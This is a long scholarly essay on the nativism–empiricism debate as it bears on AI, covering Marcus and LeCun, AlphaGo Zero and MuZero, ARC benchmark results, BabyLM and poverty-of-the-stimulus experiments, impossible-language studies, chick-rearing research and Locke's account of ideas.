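Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, lists the ten things he proposed to build in:

- representations of objects
- structured representations, like those of algebra
- operations on variables
- the distinction between a kind of thing and an instance of it
- the ability to represent sets, places, paths, obstacles and lasting individuals
- a way to represent what an object can be used for
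- closeness in space and time
- causality
- translation invariance
- the ability to weigh costs against benefits

Marcus took some of these from his own 2001 book on symbols in the mind and others from Spelke's research on infants. When the philosopher David Chalmers, who was moderating, asked about the list, LeCun answered that none of the ten had to be innate, though he could still have expected a capable system to learn them all. The list is less domain-specific than the announcement suggests. Operations on variables, for example, apply to any subject, so an origin empiricist could accept them as part of a faculty.

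Both men thought that learning needs some structure and that deep learning was missing something. Four months later, speaking with the linguist Christopher Manning, LeCun called structure a "necessary evil" because every built-in assumption is wrong for some of the data, according to See (2018), who moderated the discussion. Later that year he tweeted that it was "quite obvious to everyone that we are missing something" (quoted in The Next Web, 2018).

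Marcus and LeCun disagreed most sharply about translation invariance, the tolerance for shifts in position that convolution helps to build in. LeCun is best known for his work on convolution. Marcus points out that LeCun's 1989 paper concluded that networks generalise better when engineers build in more knowledge. Buckner suspects LeCun only meant that brains must achieve the invariance differently from current networks, and notes that LeCun was willing to build in local connections, which link each unit to a small patch of the input.

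LeCun's later remarks fit Marcus's reading better. According to See, LeCun said that the brain learns the same edge detectors without innate convolution, and that a network without such constraints would work just as well but take longer to train. The second claim has since held for vision transformers trained on enough labelled pictures.

### Marcus's formula

Marcus's 2018 paper is the source of the formula that Rushing and Herrmann thought Buckner could have used:

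cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

In a chess program, the algorithms (a) might include a search procedure, the format of representation (r) might be a grid of 64 squares, the innate knowledge (k) the rules, and the experience (e) the games it has played. Nobody can calculate with the formula, because Marcus does not define f or say how to measure the variables. He attributes to Locke essentially the blank-slate view, in which r and k are zero and a is a minimal learning rule, and he attributes a similar view to LeCun. He argues that neither a nor r can be zero, because every learner needs some procedure and some way of representing its input.

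Buckner objects that these settings describe extreme behaviourism. Locke accepted innate faculties, so in Marcus's terms he set *k* to zero but let *a* be rich. Buckner would like nativists and empiricists to build competing systems and see which succeed, but he thinks the contest would be unfair if empiricists could use only what Marcus allows them.

This objection is to the values Marcus chose, since the formula allows powerful algorithms. But the formula also obscures the distinction that matters most to Buckner, between domain-general and domain-specific innate machinery. Marcus lets each innate variable be either kind, so a general memory store and an innate grammar both count simply as more innate machinery.

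Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Marcus (2022), in *5 myths about learning and innateness*, writes that nativists only have to think that "some nontrivial stuff is innate", and complains that their opponents stretch "empiricism" to cover every possible process. Buckner is a nativist by Marcus's definition but an empiricist by Laurence and Margolis's. Marcus is a nativist even by theirs, because he expects some innate mechanisms to be specific to particular subjects.

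### What AlphaGo Zero was given and what it learned

Two weeks after the debate, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying any human games. It trained in four steps:

1. A network receives a position. It outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
2. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search explores promising moves and the replies to them, using the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. This gives each move an improved probability π.
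3. The program plays whole games against itself using the improved probabilities. The rules determine the actual result z.
4. Gradient descent lowers the loss (z − v)² − Σ π log p, which brings v closer to the actual result and p closer to the findings of the search.

The network therefore learns from the search. After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind claimed that this system learned "tabula rasa," and Marcus replied by listing what its programmers had built in.

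| Ingredient | Where it came from | Does it apply beyond Go? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and layout of the board | Programmers | No |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Programmers | Yes, to many problems with distinct choices |
| Convolution | Programmers | Yes, though they chose its settings for Go |
| Treating rotated and reflected boards alike | Programmers | Sometimes, but not to chess |
| Which moves are promising and which positions are winning | Play against itself | No |

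Marcus counts everything the programmers supplied as innate. DeepMind's researchers meant that the system started without any knowledge of strategy, which is also true. Buckner counts a built-in ingredient against empiricism only if it is specific to a domain. He is suspicious of the settings chosen for Go, but he qualifies this by noting that a layer has to have some size, and that its size is hardly the kind of innate knowledge rationalists had in mind. The rules are clearly specific to Go, although people are usually taught them too.

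The search made the program much stronger. A larger version that trained for 40 days had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about three games in four. But even without search, the network was nearly as strong as the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, so training had stored in it much of what was learned through search. The symmetries of the board were not essential, since DeepMind's next system, AlphaZero, did not use them and won 60 of 100 games of Go against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

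### MuZero

In 2019 DeepMind introduced MuZero, which had to plan without knowing the rules. It learned three functions:

s = h(observations)

(r, s′) = g(s, action)

(p, v) = f(s)

The function h turns a board position, or the latest images from an Atari game, into a list of numbers s. Given s and a possible action, g predicts the immediate reward r and the next list s′. The function f suggests moves and estimates the final result, as AlphaGo Zero's network did. Tree search looks ahead by applying g repeatedly instead of using the game's rules. Training corrects the predicted rewards, moves and results, but does not require s to resemble a board.

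MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. Marcus had predicted that a system for both board games and video games would probably need more innate machinery than a system for either alone. MuZero used less built-in knowledge of particular games than AlphaZero, but its programmers still gave it the legal moves in the actual position and the winner of each game, and they kept tree search.

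Marcus thinks DeepMind's reliance on tree search supports the view, which he shares with Chomsky and Pinker, that people have innate machinery for representing trees, such as the branching structure of a sentence. This is weak support, because a tree of moves represents alternative futures, while a sentence's tree represents how its words group together. Marcus also thinks people probably learn to search through possible moves.

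### Core knowledge

The positive case for innate knowledge rests largely on how people learn, since game programs show only what such programs need. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) pointed out that DeepMind's deep Q-network had about 924 hours of experience with each Atari game, while the person it was compared with had about two. People can also adopt a new goal immediately, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas the network would need retraining.

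Lake and his colleagues proposed that people rely on "start-up software" that includes intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. People use intuitive physics to expect, for example, that objects persist and don't pass through each other, and intuitive psychology to understand others as having goals and beliefs. Lake and his colleagues left open whether this software is innate or learned very early. How quickly people learn Atari games is now weaker evidence for the proposal, because EfficientZero, a 2021 system based on MuZero, had a median score slightly above the human level across 26 games after two hours of play on each.

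In her theory of core knowledge, Spelke makes the stronger claim that such knowledge is innate. In an email that Marcus quotes, she lists six systems: objects, agents, social beings, approximate number, the geometry of places and the geometry of shapes. She doubts there are many more, because an infant with too many systems would struggle to work out which one to use.

In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested whether five-month-olds expect a hidden object to continue to exist. The infants watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The researchers then put a box behind it. The screen either stopped when it reached the hidden box or swung through the full 180 degrees as if the box were gone. The infants looked longer at the full swing, even though that movement was the familiar one.

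Critics such as Susan Rivera argued that infants may simply prefer to watch a longer movement. Some other well-known findings have not replicated. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who pushes it down. In a 2024 replication across 37 laboratories, only about half of the infants chose the helper. This failure concerns social judgment, so it doesn't undermine the evidence about objects.

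Even if a result at five months were secure, the infants would have had five months to learn. Newborn animals provide clearer evidence, since researchers can control everything they have seen. Marcus cites a study in which newborn chicks distinguished the movement of living things from other movement. He also suggests why evolution might build in what an animal could learn. A young ibex on a cliff could die from a fall before it learned to avoid one. Human infants have less need to know such things at birth, because adults carry and protect them.

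LeCun emphasises how slowly some physical knowledge develops. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that most six-month-olds do not yet know that every object falls, but ten-month-olds do, and that babies test this by throwing toys from their highchairs. In 2025 Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues described a network that had learned from videos by predicting their missing parts. On one test it distinguished possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, 98% of the time. Versions trained on only a week of video still did better than chance. A system can therefore learn something about object permanence without anyone programming it in, though infants may not learn it this way.

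### Pearl on causal knowledge

The computer scientist Judea Pearl asks for less innate structure than Spelke does. According to Buckner, Pearl insists only on rich mechanisms for representing causes and reasoning about them. He criticises a "radical empiricism" that tries to get all knowledge from conditional probabilities in data.

Suppose lights A and B are always on or off together, and each is on half the time. Pearl writes do(A = 1) for switching A on by hand, as opposed to seeing that it is on.

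If A controls B: P(B = 1 | A = 1) = 1 and P(B = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 1

If B controls A: P(B = 1 | A = 1) = 1 and P(B = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.5

No amount of watching can distinguish these cases, because the first probability is the same in both. A learner needs either a prior assumption or a chance to use the switch.

Children constantly get chances to act and see the effects, and MuZero's function g predicted the effects of actions. Pearl's objection is therefore strongest against systems that only observe, and against Hume's attempt to explain the idea of causation by our experience of one kind of event regularly following another. A learner also has to treat acting differently from observing, but this distinction applies to every subject. Buckner suggests that a general faculty of imagination might supply some of what Pearl wants.

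### The ARC tests

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule, such as keeping only the largest shape, turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

Chollet thought that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce skill at almost anything. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns. To compare people and machines fairly, he designed tasks that require only knowledge of objects, goals, counting and simple geometry, similar to Spelke's core knowledge. He did not require anyone to program this knowledge into a machine.

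| Version | Human results | AI results |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1: grids | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2: harder grids | At least two people solved every task | 91.25% (contest winner, December 2026), up from 24.03% in 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions | People solved all 135 games | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026), after every model scored below 1% at the launch in March |

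The human results for the first two versions come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The Decoder reported the results at the launch of the third version, and Faisal (2026) reported the December results in *ARC Prize 2026*. The contests for the second and third versions limit how much computation entries can use. Faisal gives the winning score in the third version's contest as 72.56%.

Scores on the third version also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model selected, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with another harness, and Constantin (2026) attributed the difference to the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The second harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations,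 according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. These features help with memory, which Buckner treats as a separate faculty, but give the model no knowledge of objects or goals.

Some designers build in more. Tycho, a system on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, can produce a program that simulates the game, test it against the evidence and use it to plan. It scored 100% on the public demonstration games in July 2026. Testing a model against evidence is useful in almost any subject, so an origin empiricist could accept this addition.

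These results refute the claim that AI can solve such tasks only if programmers give it core knowledge. They are much weaker evidence about children. Large models learn from trillions of words written by people who already think in terms of objects and goals. Some also train on similar puzzles, and OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on most of ARC's public training tasks. A nativist can therefore argue that massive training substituted for the innate knowledge that evolution gives a child. By Chollet's standard, a system that needs far more experience to reach the same skill is less intelligent.

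Limiting the training data gives a better test. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a network with 7 million weights on puzzles, without any text. It reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Jolicoeur-Martineau didn't give the network a concept of an object, but did supply some knowledge of which differences don't matter by including rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of the puzzles in the training data.

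### Marcus, LeCun and Lake in 2025 and 2026

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote compact symbolic descriptions of the games, including the positions of parts and the effects of controls. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating", since he had long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He cautioned that nobody knew how robust the ability was, and that little was known about how the system worked. Structured representations and operations on variables were among the things Marcus had wanted to build in. If the ability came from training instead, the result supports his view that symbols are valuable, but it also supports LeCun's position on innateness.

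LeCun does not regard language models as proof that he was right. In LeCun and Manyika, he argues that a pure language model cannot plan in unfamiliar situations, a claim that GPT-6 Astra's success in new games makes hard to extend to current systems. He prefers the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder E turns an observation x and a later observation y into lists of numbers, and a predictor P tries to get from the first list to the second:

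loss = ‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

The loss is the squared difference between the predicted list and the actual one. Since the network doesn't have to predict every pixel, E can leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. E could also reduce the loss to zero by giving the same output for every input, so designers have to prevent that.

JEPA supplies a rule for deciding what to leave out, which Locke's account of abstraction lacked. The system learns its own representations, but LeCun wants to build in an encoder, a predictor and a search procedure for planning. These built-in parts are closer to Buckner's general faculties than to the minimal learning rule in Marcus's description of empiricism.

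Lake's emphasis has changed the most. In 2025 Griffiths, Lake and colleagues concluded that neural networks now show abilities that once seemed to require symbols, such as combining familiar ideas in new ways and producing sentences with new structures. But they think babies start with powerful biases, apparently including tendencies to track objects and infer causes. They take language models' need for enormous amounts of text as evidence that the models lack humanlike biases. If they are right, the best remaining argument for nativism is about how much experience a learner needs. Researchers can test that argument by training models on about as much experience as a child gets.

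## Tests of what a child's amount of data can teach

Nativist arguments about the amount of experience have focused on language. In the 1960s Chomsky proposed that children hear too little to work out their grammar by general learning alone. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Researchers now test this argument with language models, and run similar tests with vision models trained on what one child or a newborn chick has seen.

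### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

The standard example is how English speakers form yes-or-no questions. They turn "The dog is hungry" into "Is the dog hungry?", which fits at least two rules:

- The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb, such as "is" or "can", to the front.
- The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause to the front, so it depends on how the words group together.

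The linear rule turns "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", while the hierarchical rule gives the correct "Is the dog that is barking hungry?"

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the argument in five steps. Applied to questions, they are:

1. A child has to find the correct rule among many possible ones.
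2. The sentences a child hears do not rule out most of the wrong ones.
3. Children reliably find the correct rule anyway.
4. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learner could do this with the same sentences.
5. Therefore children have biases specific to language that guide them to it.

The fourth step is too weak to support the fifth. The conclusion follows only if no general-purpose learner could succeed, so even one that succeeded on the same evidence would defeat the argument.

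The second step rests on counts of what children hear. Julie Legate and Charles Yang estimated in 2002 that fewer than 0.1% of the sentences spoken to children can distinguish between the two rules. Even at half that rate, a child would hear 500 of them in every million sentences. For the third step, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had children ask such questions in 1987. Children under about four and a half got 38% right and older children got 80% right, but none of the mistakes followed the linear rule.

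The success of a model trained on trillions of words does not rebut the argument, because the model may have learned from evidence that children never get. Children hear roughly 10 to 50 million words by age five, and a trillion is 20,000 times the higher figure. Success with a child's amount of data could rebut the argument, but failure would not prove it, since some other general-purpose learner might still succeed.

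### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is an annual competition, begun in 2023, to train the best language model on a limited number of words. One track allows 100 million words and another 10 million. The organisers supply a mixture of speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles, but competitors may choose other text. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50% on average.

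In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compared the results of several rounds and related studies. The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and their pooled judgments score 96%. Most of the learning therefore happened within the first 10 million words, and ten times more text closed only part of the remaining gap between the model and people.

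GPT-BERT won the second round, in 2024. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that no new entry in the third round's 100-million-word track had a higher overall score. Many competitors tried training the model on simple text before complex text, the order in which a child might encounter them, but changes to the architecture or the training task worked better. The fourth round, in 2026, added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the highest BLiMP score in any of these languages on the 6 May leaderboard was 80.75%, for English.

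One earlier track let models learn from pictures as well as text, and another let them learn from a larger model's feedback. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain that they merged both into the other tracks because few teams entered them. No model trained with pictures had beaten the organisers' own, and no model trained with feedback had beaten the best text-only models. These results are weak evidence that such experience doesn't matter to children, since only one team entered the picture track in 2025.

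The competition also gives models an advantage over children by letting them go through the same text repeatedly. Since 2025 they have been limited to ten passes, but earlier entries could make more. The organisers once defended repetition by arguing that people can learn from memories of what they heard. An origin empiricist could compare this repetition to experience replay, but nobody has shown that children replay sentences word for word.

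BabyLM supports the claim that a system can learn a good deal of grammar without an innate grammar. It offers less support for claims about how a child might do so. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that what a model learns from so little text depends heavily on its architecture, starting weights and training method. Over four rounds, the competition has selected those features for their success with language. A child would need something equivalent, even though these features aren't rules of grammar, and the competition doesn't show where the child would get it.

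Some abilities of large models may need far more text than a child encounters. Charpentier and colleagues note that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Ten passes through 100 million words fall short of that amount.

### Linear and hierarchical rules

BLiMP covers grammar broadly, but the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about constructions for which children hear little direct evidence. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on 9.6 million words from recorded conversations with children, then tested them on questions like the one about the barking dog. The networks did not follow the hierarchical rule.

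The training task can change this outcome. In 2018 Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that networks trained only to turn statements into questions learned a linear rule. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues reported in 2025 that networks learned the hierarchical rule from the same sentences when they were trained to predict every word. Predicting every word pushes a network to learn how all the parts of a sentence fit together, and it is no more specific to language than the original task. But the sentences came from a small artificial grammar, so the result shows how a general learner could find the rule in data tidier than the speech children hear.

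Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test. They built collections of 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three quarters of it transcribed speech, and removed every sentence that gave direct evidence for the rules they were testing. Besides questions, they tested three other constructions:

- "Islands" are phrases that a question word cannot come out of. English allows "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
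- Reflexives must refer to something nearby. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the last word cannot be "himself".
- "Want to" sometimes cannot become "wanna". Nobody shortens "Who do you want to laugh?" to "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The table shows how often transformers gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The children's figures come from older studies with different tasks, such as acting out a sentence with toys, so the comparison is rough.

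| Construction | 10 million words, direct evidence removed | 50 million words, direct evidence removed | 100 million words, nothing removed | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 80% (up to age 5) |
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 78–92.5% (age 4–5) |
| Reflexives | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 89.4% (age 6) |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 92.1% | no figure |

Restoring the direct evidence made no consistent difference. Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn hierarchical patterns from indirect evidence, such as related constructions, whereas the argument assumes that a learner without direct evidence has nothing else to learn from.

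The paper's own comparison model makes this doubtful for two of the four tests. It predicts each word from the four before it, so it cannot represent how clauses fit together. Yet with 10 million words it scored 60.7% on questions, better than the transformer, and 77.4% on "wanna". A model can therefore score above 50% on these tests using only short sequences of words. The evidence from reflexives is better, since the simple model scored below 50% there while the transformers improved with more text.

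The models still fail most clearly on questions, and more text did not help. Yang and colleagues tried adding three biases towards grammar, which a nativist might expect to solve the problem: training first on nested brackets, steering attention by each sentence's grammatical structure, and starting with a short memory that grew, much as Elman had done in 1993. All three improved scores on broad grammar tests, but they helped unevenly with the four constructions and did not bring the models up to children's level. So children seem to have some advantage over these networks that isn't simply a preference for hierarchy.

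### Impossible languages

Linguists who believe in an innate grammar also expect that no child could learn certain languages. Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in 2023 that language models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If so, a model's success with English would reveal little about why human languages are the way they are.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, put this to the test. They rewrote the BabyLM text in several unnatural ways and trained the small language model GPT-2 on each version, five times over. Some versions shuffled each sentence at random. Others used a fixed reordering for each sentence length, or reversed part of the sentence. In the subtlest version, the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural came four words after the verb, so the model had to count. They measured learning by perplexity:

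perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token of a text with N tokens. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better. Models trained on ordinary English reached low perplexity fastest. Models trained on random shuffles had the highest perplexity, followed by those trained on fixed reorderings.

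The random shuffles prove little, because six different words can come in 720 orders and no learner could predict which order a shuffle will produce. The fixed reorderings are more informative. Each English sentence turns into exactly one scrambled sentence of the same length, so a perfect predictor would have the same perplexity in both languages. If GPT-2 does worse on the scrambled one, the difference must come from its biases. Kallini and colleagues point to information locality, the tendency in real languages for words that help predict each other to be close together. A preference for nearby clues is useful for many kinds of data, so an origin empiricist can accept it.

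Other researchers dispute the finding. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) used the same method on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. In most cases GPT-2 learned the impossible version as easily as the real one, and sometimes more easily. Some of the changes made to the real languages were slight, such as swapping the first and third words, but others broke up phrases throughout the sentence. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell, 2025) argues that the languages that are harder for models to learn are just more complex or more random. Tim Hunter objected that Kallini and colleagues had never compared a counting rule with one based on phrases. In their ordinary version the marker came directly after the verb, a pattern that a model can also learn without learning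 anything about phrases.

Model size also matters. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that, after further training, models with billions of weights did about as well on impossible languages as on possible ones, while models with millions did much worse. So Chomsky's claim may be roughly right about large models but wrong about some small ones.

What people can learn is also uncertain. In 1993 Neil Smith and colleagues taught an invented language called Epun to Christopher, a man with an extraordinary gift for languages. According to *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024), neither he nor the comparison group could learn the rules in Epun that ignored sentence structure. But in a 2003 study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, adults learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as they learned real Italian. The researchers found different brain activity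 for the two, so Chomsky's defenders also cite the study.

These experiments test whether models learn as people do. They don't affect the weaker claim that a system can learn English without an innate grammar, because a learner that can also learn a language with counting rules has still learned English.

### Word order without examples

English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs". Languages around the world tend to put the adjective closest to the noun, then the number, then a word like "these". Adults who learn an invented language prefer such orders even when each phrase they were taught had only one of these words, so the preference seems to be a bias they bring with them.

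In *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) gave language models a similar task. They took 100 million tokens from Wikipedia and split up every phrase that combined two such words, so that "these two dogs" became "these dogs" and "two dogs". They then compared the probabilities the models gave to the two possible orders in 150 new phrases. The smallest model gave the human-like order the higher probability 76% of the time, and the two larger models did so 73% and 70% of the time.

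The usual explanation for the human preference is that adjectives are more closely associated with particular nouns than numbers are. That association didn't account for the models' choices. Their preference was also strongest for phrases like "these two dogs", whereas people's is usually strongest for "these" with an adjective. The models' preference may come from phrases with "the", such as "the two dogs". These could remain because the filter covered only demonstratives, numbers and adjectives, and a model might treat "these" like "the".

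The result is good evidence that a learner can acquire this preference without a language-specific bias or direct examples. It is weaker evidence about people, because the pattern was different and the training made up to 40 passes through encyclopedia text written for adults.

### Piantadosi, Chomsky's defenders, and Futrell and Mahowald

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi drew the strongest conclusion from language models in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), arguing that they learn syntax without the innate principles Chomsky thought necessary. Bazin and colleagues answer that the experiments with limited data don't support this, because the models still fall short of people, especially on the constructions that matter most to the argument. They add that these experiments don't show that an innate grammar is necessary either. That seems right, and it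 leaves the fourth step of the argument neither proved nor refuted.

Chomsky's defenders often reject the comparison. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues call language models "useless for linguistics" because the models work with probabilities and strings of words, while the human mind builds hierarchical structures. The linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that a system trained on strings can represent more than strings, just as people who learn language from sounds can represent more than sounds. Researchers have found hierarchical structure inside trained models and shown that changing it alters what the models produce.

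Futrell and Mahowald don't think this removes the question of innateness. They write that language models "open up the range of (possibly innate) inductive biases" to look for in people. In older theories, a learner chose among a few grammars by setting switches. The learner might instead start with many mild preferences, some useful for many kinds of data and others specific to language. They think the models are evidence only against the idea that the necessary biases must be both specific to language and absolute.

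Some critics think this position only appears moderate. Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz also object that every learner has absolute limits, since it can't consider rules that no computer could compute, and that a network's biases are specific to its architecture. Futrell and Mahowald answer that in this sense all learners have hard constraints and all are domain-specific, so the terms don't distinguish one learner from another. Futrell and Mahowald's position is compatible with origin empiricism but doesn't establish it. If some of the mild preferences are innate and concern only language, Laurence and Margolis would count them in favour of nativism.

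### One child's view, and a newborn chick's

Researchers can record much of what a learner sees. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues reported training a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that an Australian boy wore on his head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking hours. The researchers paired about 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly from his parents. Like CLIP, the network learned to produce similar lists of numbers for a frame and an utterance from the same moment, and less similar ones for a mismatched pair.

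The researchers then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four pictures from the boy's recordings. It chose the picture that matched the word 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scored 67%. When the researchers scrambled which utterances went with which frames before training, the network's score dropped almost to chance, so it had learned from the pairing of what people said with what the boy was seeing.

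This is close to Locke's account of a child who attaches names to things it often meets, and shows that real childhood experience contains enough information to learn some names without innate categories. The test covered only 22 categories, nearly all of them everyday objects. The network also received separate written words, whereas the boy had to pick words out of a stream of sound. Its accuracy was only 35% on new pictures of objects on plain backgrounds.

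A child's recordings still leave out most of what the child saw. Justin Wood and Samantha Wood avoid this problem by raising newborn chicks in chambers where the only objects appear on screens. In one experiment, each chick spent its first week with a single virtual object that turned through just 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first object they see, so in the second week the researchers showed that object from unfamiliar angles beside a different object and tested whether the chick approached the familiar one. Most chicks recognised their object from the new angles.

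In 2023 Lalit Pandey and the Woods trained vision transformers on images of a virtual copy of the chamber, as seen by a simulated chick. The networks learned, without labels, to give similar outputs to images close together in time. They recognised the object from new angles as well as the chicks did, although they had no innate idea of an object. Because the networks and the chicks had nearly the same visual experience, this study gives stronger support than the language studies to an account of how an animal could learn. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the researchers used some labelled images to train the classifier that read out the networks' answers.

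Another experiment with chicks favours nativism. In 2024 the Woods, with Spelke and others, raised chicks in a virtual world where an object that went behind one screen always reappeared from behind another, as if it had teleported. The chicks saw thousands of these events and never saw a normal one. When tested, they still searched where the object had disappeared, as did chicks raised with normal objects. A learner that relied only on what it had seen should have expected objects to teleport. The researchers concluded that chicks develop object permanence before they hatch. An empiricist could suggest that spontaneous activity in the visual system trains that system before hatching, but would then have to explain how activity that involves no objects could teach a chick that objects persist.

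## Whether training on text counts as learning from experience

Researchers who train a language model on as many words as a child hears treat the text as the model's experience. Locke and Hume would have objected, because they held that ideas come from sensation and from reflection, which is the mind's awareness of its own operations, and that words only call up ideas a person already has. On this theory, a system trained only on text would have no idea of red, no matter how much text it was trained on.

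### Pineapples and trumpets

Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, held that words stand for "nothing but the ideas in the mind of him that uses them". A child who has noticed only the colour of gold uses "gold" to mean that colour, and will call the same colour in a peacock's tail gold. Someone who knows that gold is also heavy and can melt means more by the word. Locke thought people often use words as parrots do, without having the ideas, because they learn many words before the ideas those words stand for.

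A person can get a new idea from words only by combining ideas they already have. A blind man can learn what a statue is from a description, because touch has given him ideas of shape, but he can't learn what a picture is that way. Simple ideas, such as a colour or a taste, have no parts to describe. Locke challenged anyone to convey the taste of a pineapple in words. He also told of a studious blind man who, after much reading and questioning, announced that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Hume also wrote that people born blind have no ideas of colour, and that no one can form "a just idea" of a pineapple's taste without tasting one.

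Applied to a language model, the objection runs as follows:

1. Simple ideas come only from sensation and reflection.
2. Words can combine simple ideas but can't supply them.
3. A model trained on text receives only words.
4. Therefore it has no simple ideas, and no complex ideas built from them.

The conclusion is too strong even by Locke's standards, because words are themselves things that can be experienced. Locke held that the only simple idea a spoken word can give a listener is the idea of its sound. In the same way, text could supply ideas of letters, order and repetition. The text "aaa" contains three letters rather than describing them, and Locke called number the most universal idea we have. So if a language model can have ideas at all, text could give it the idea of number directly, though not the idea of how pineapple tastes. Whether a model can have ideas is a separate question,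 because Locke thought that having an idea involves being conscious of it.

### What predicting words can teach

A text-only model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. Each token adds −log p to a sum that training lowers, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose a text continues "The ripe tomato was" with "red". If the model gave "red" a probability of 0.1, the token adds 2.30 to the sum. If training raises that probability to 0.6, the token adds 0.51.

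The model never sees a tomato, but in its training text the word "red" occurs with "tomato", "blood" and "fire engine". People also write about red and orange in more similar ways than about red and blue. A model that represents such patterns can predict many sentences better, so it can learn how colours relate to each other without seeing any.

A table of distances has the same strengths and limits. If town A is 3 km from B, B is 4 km from C, and A is 5 km from C, the towns form a triangle with a right angle at B. The table doesn't show which way is north, or whether a map drawn from it is a mirror image. To find out, someone has to match the table to the landscape.

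### The octopus and the dictionary

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known modern version of the objection in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that is brilliant at statistics but has never seen the islands taps the cable and gradually learns to predict the replies. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers in the other's place. It can manage small talk, and when the islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, it can reply that it's a great idea. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what "bear" and "stick" refer to.

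Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

Language models can easily suggest ways to fend off a bear with sticks, contrary to the story's prediction. The octopus had overheard only two people, while the models learned from a great many descriptions of animals, tools and fights. Bender and Koller can still appeal to their definition, which doesn't depend on how well the octopus answers. But then the bear example adds nothing to the argument, since even perfect advice wouldn't count as understanding.

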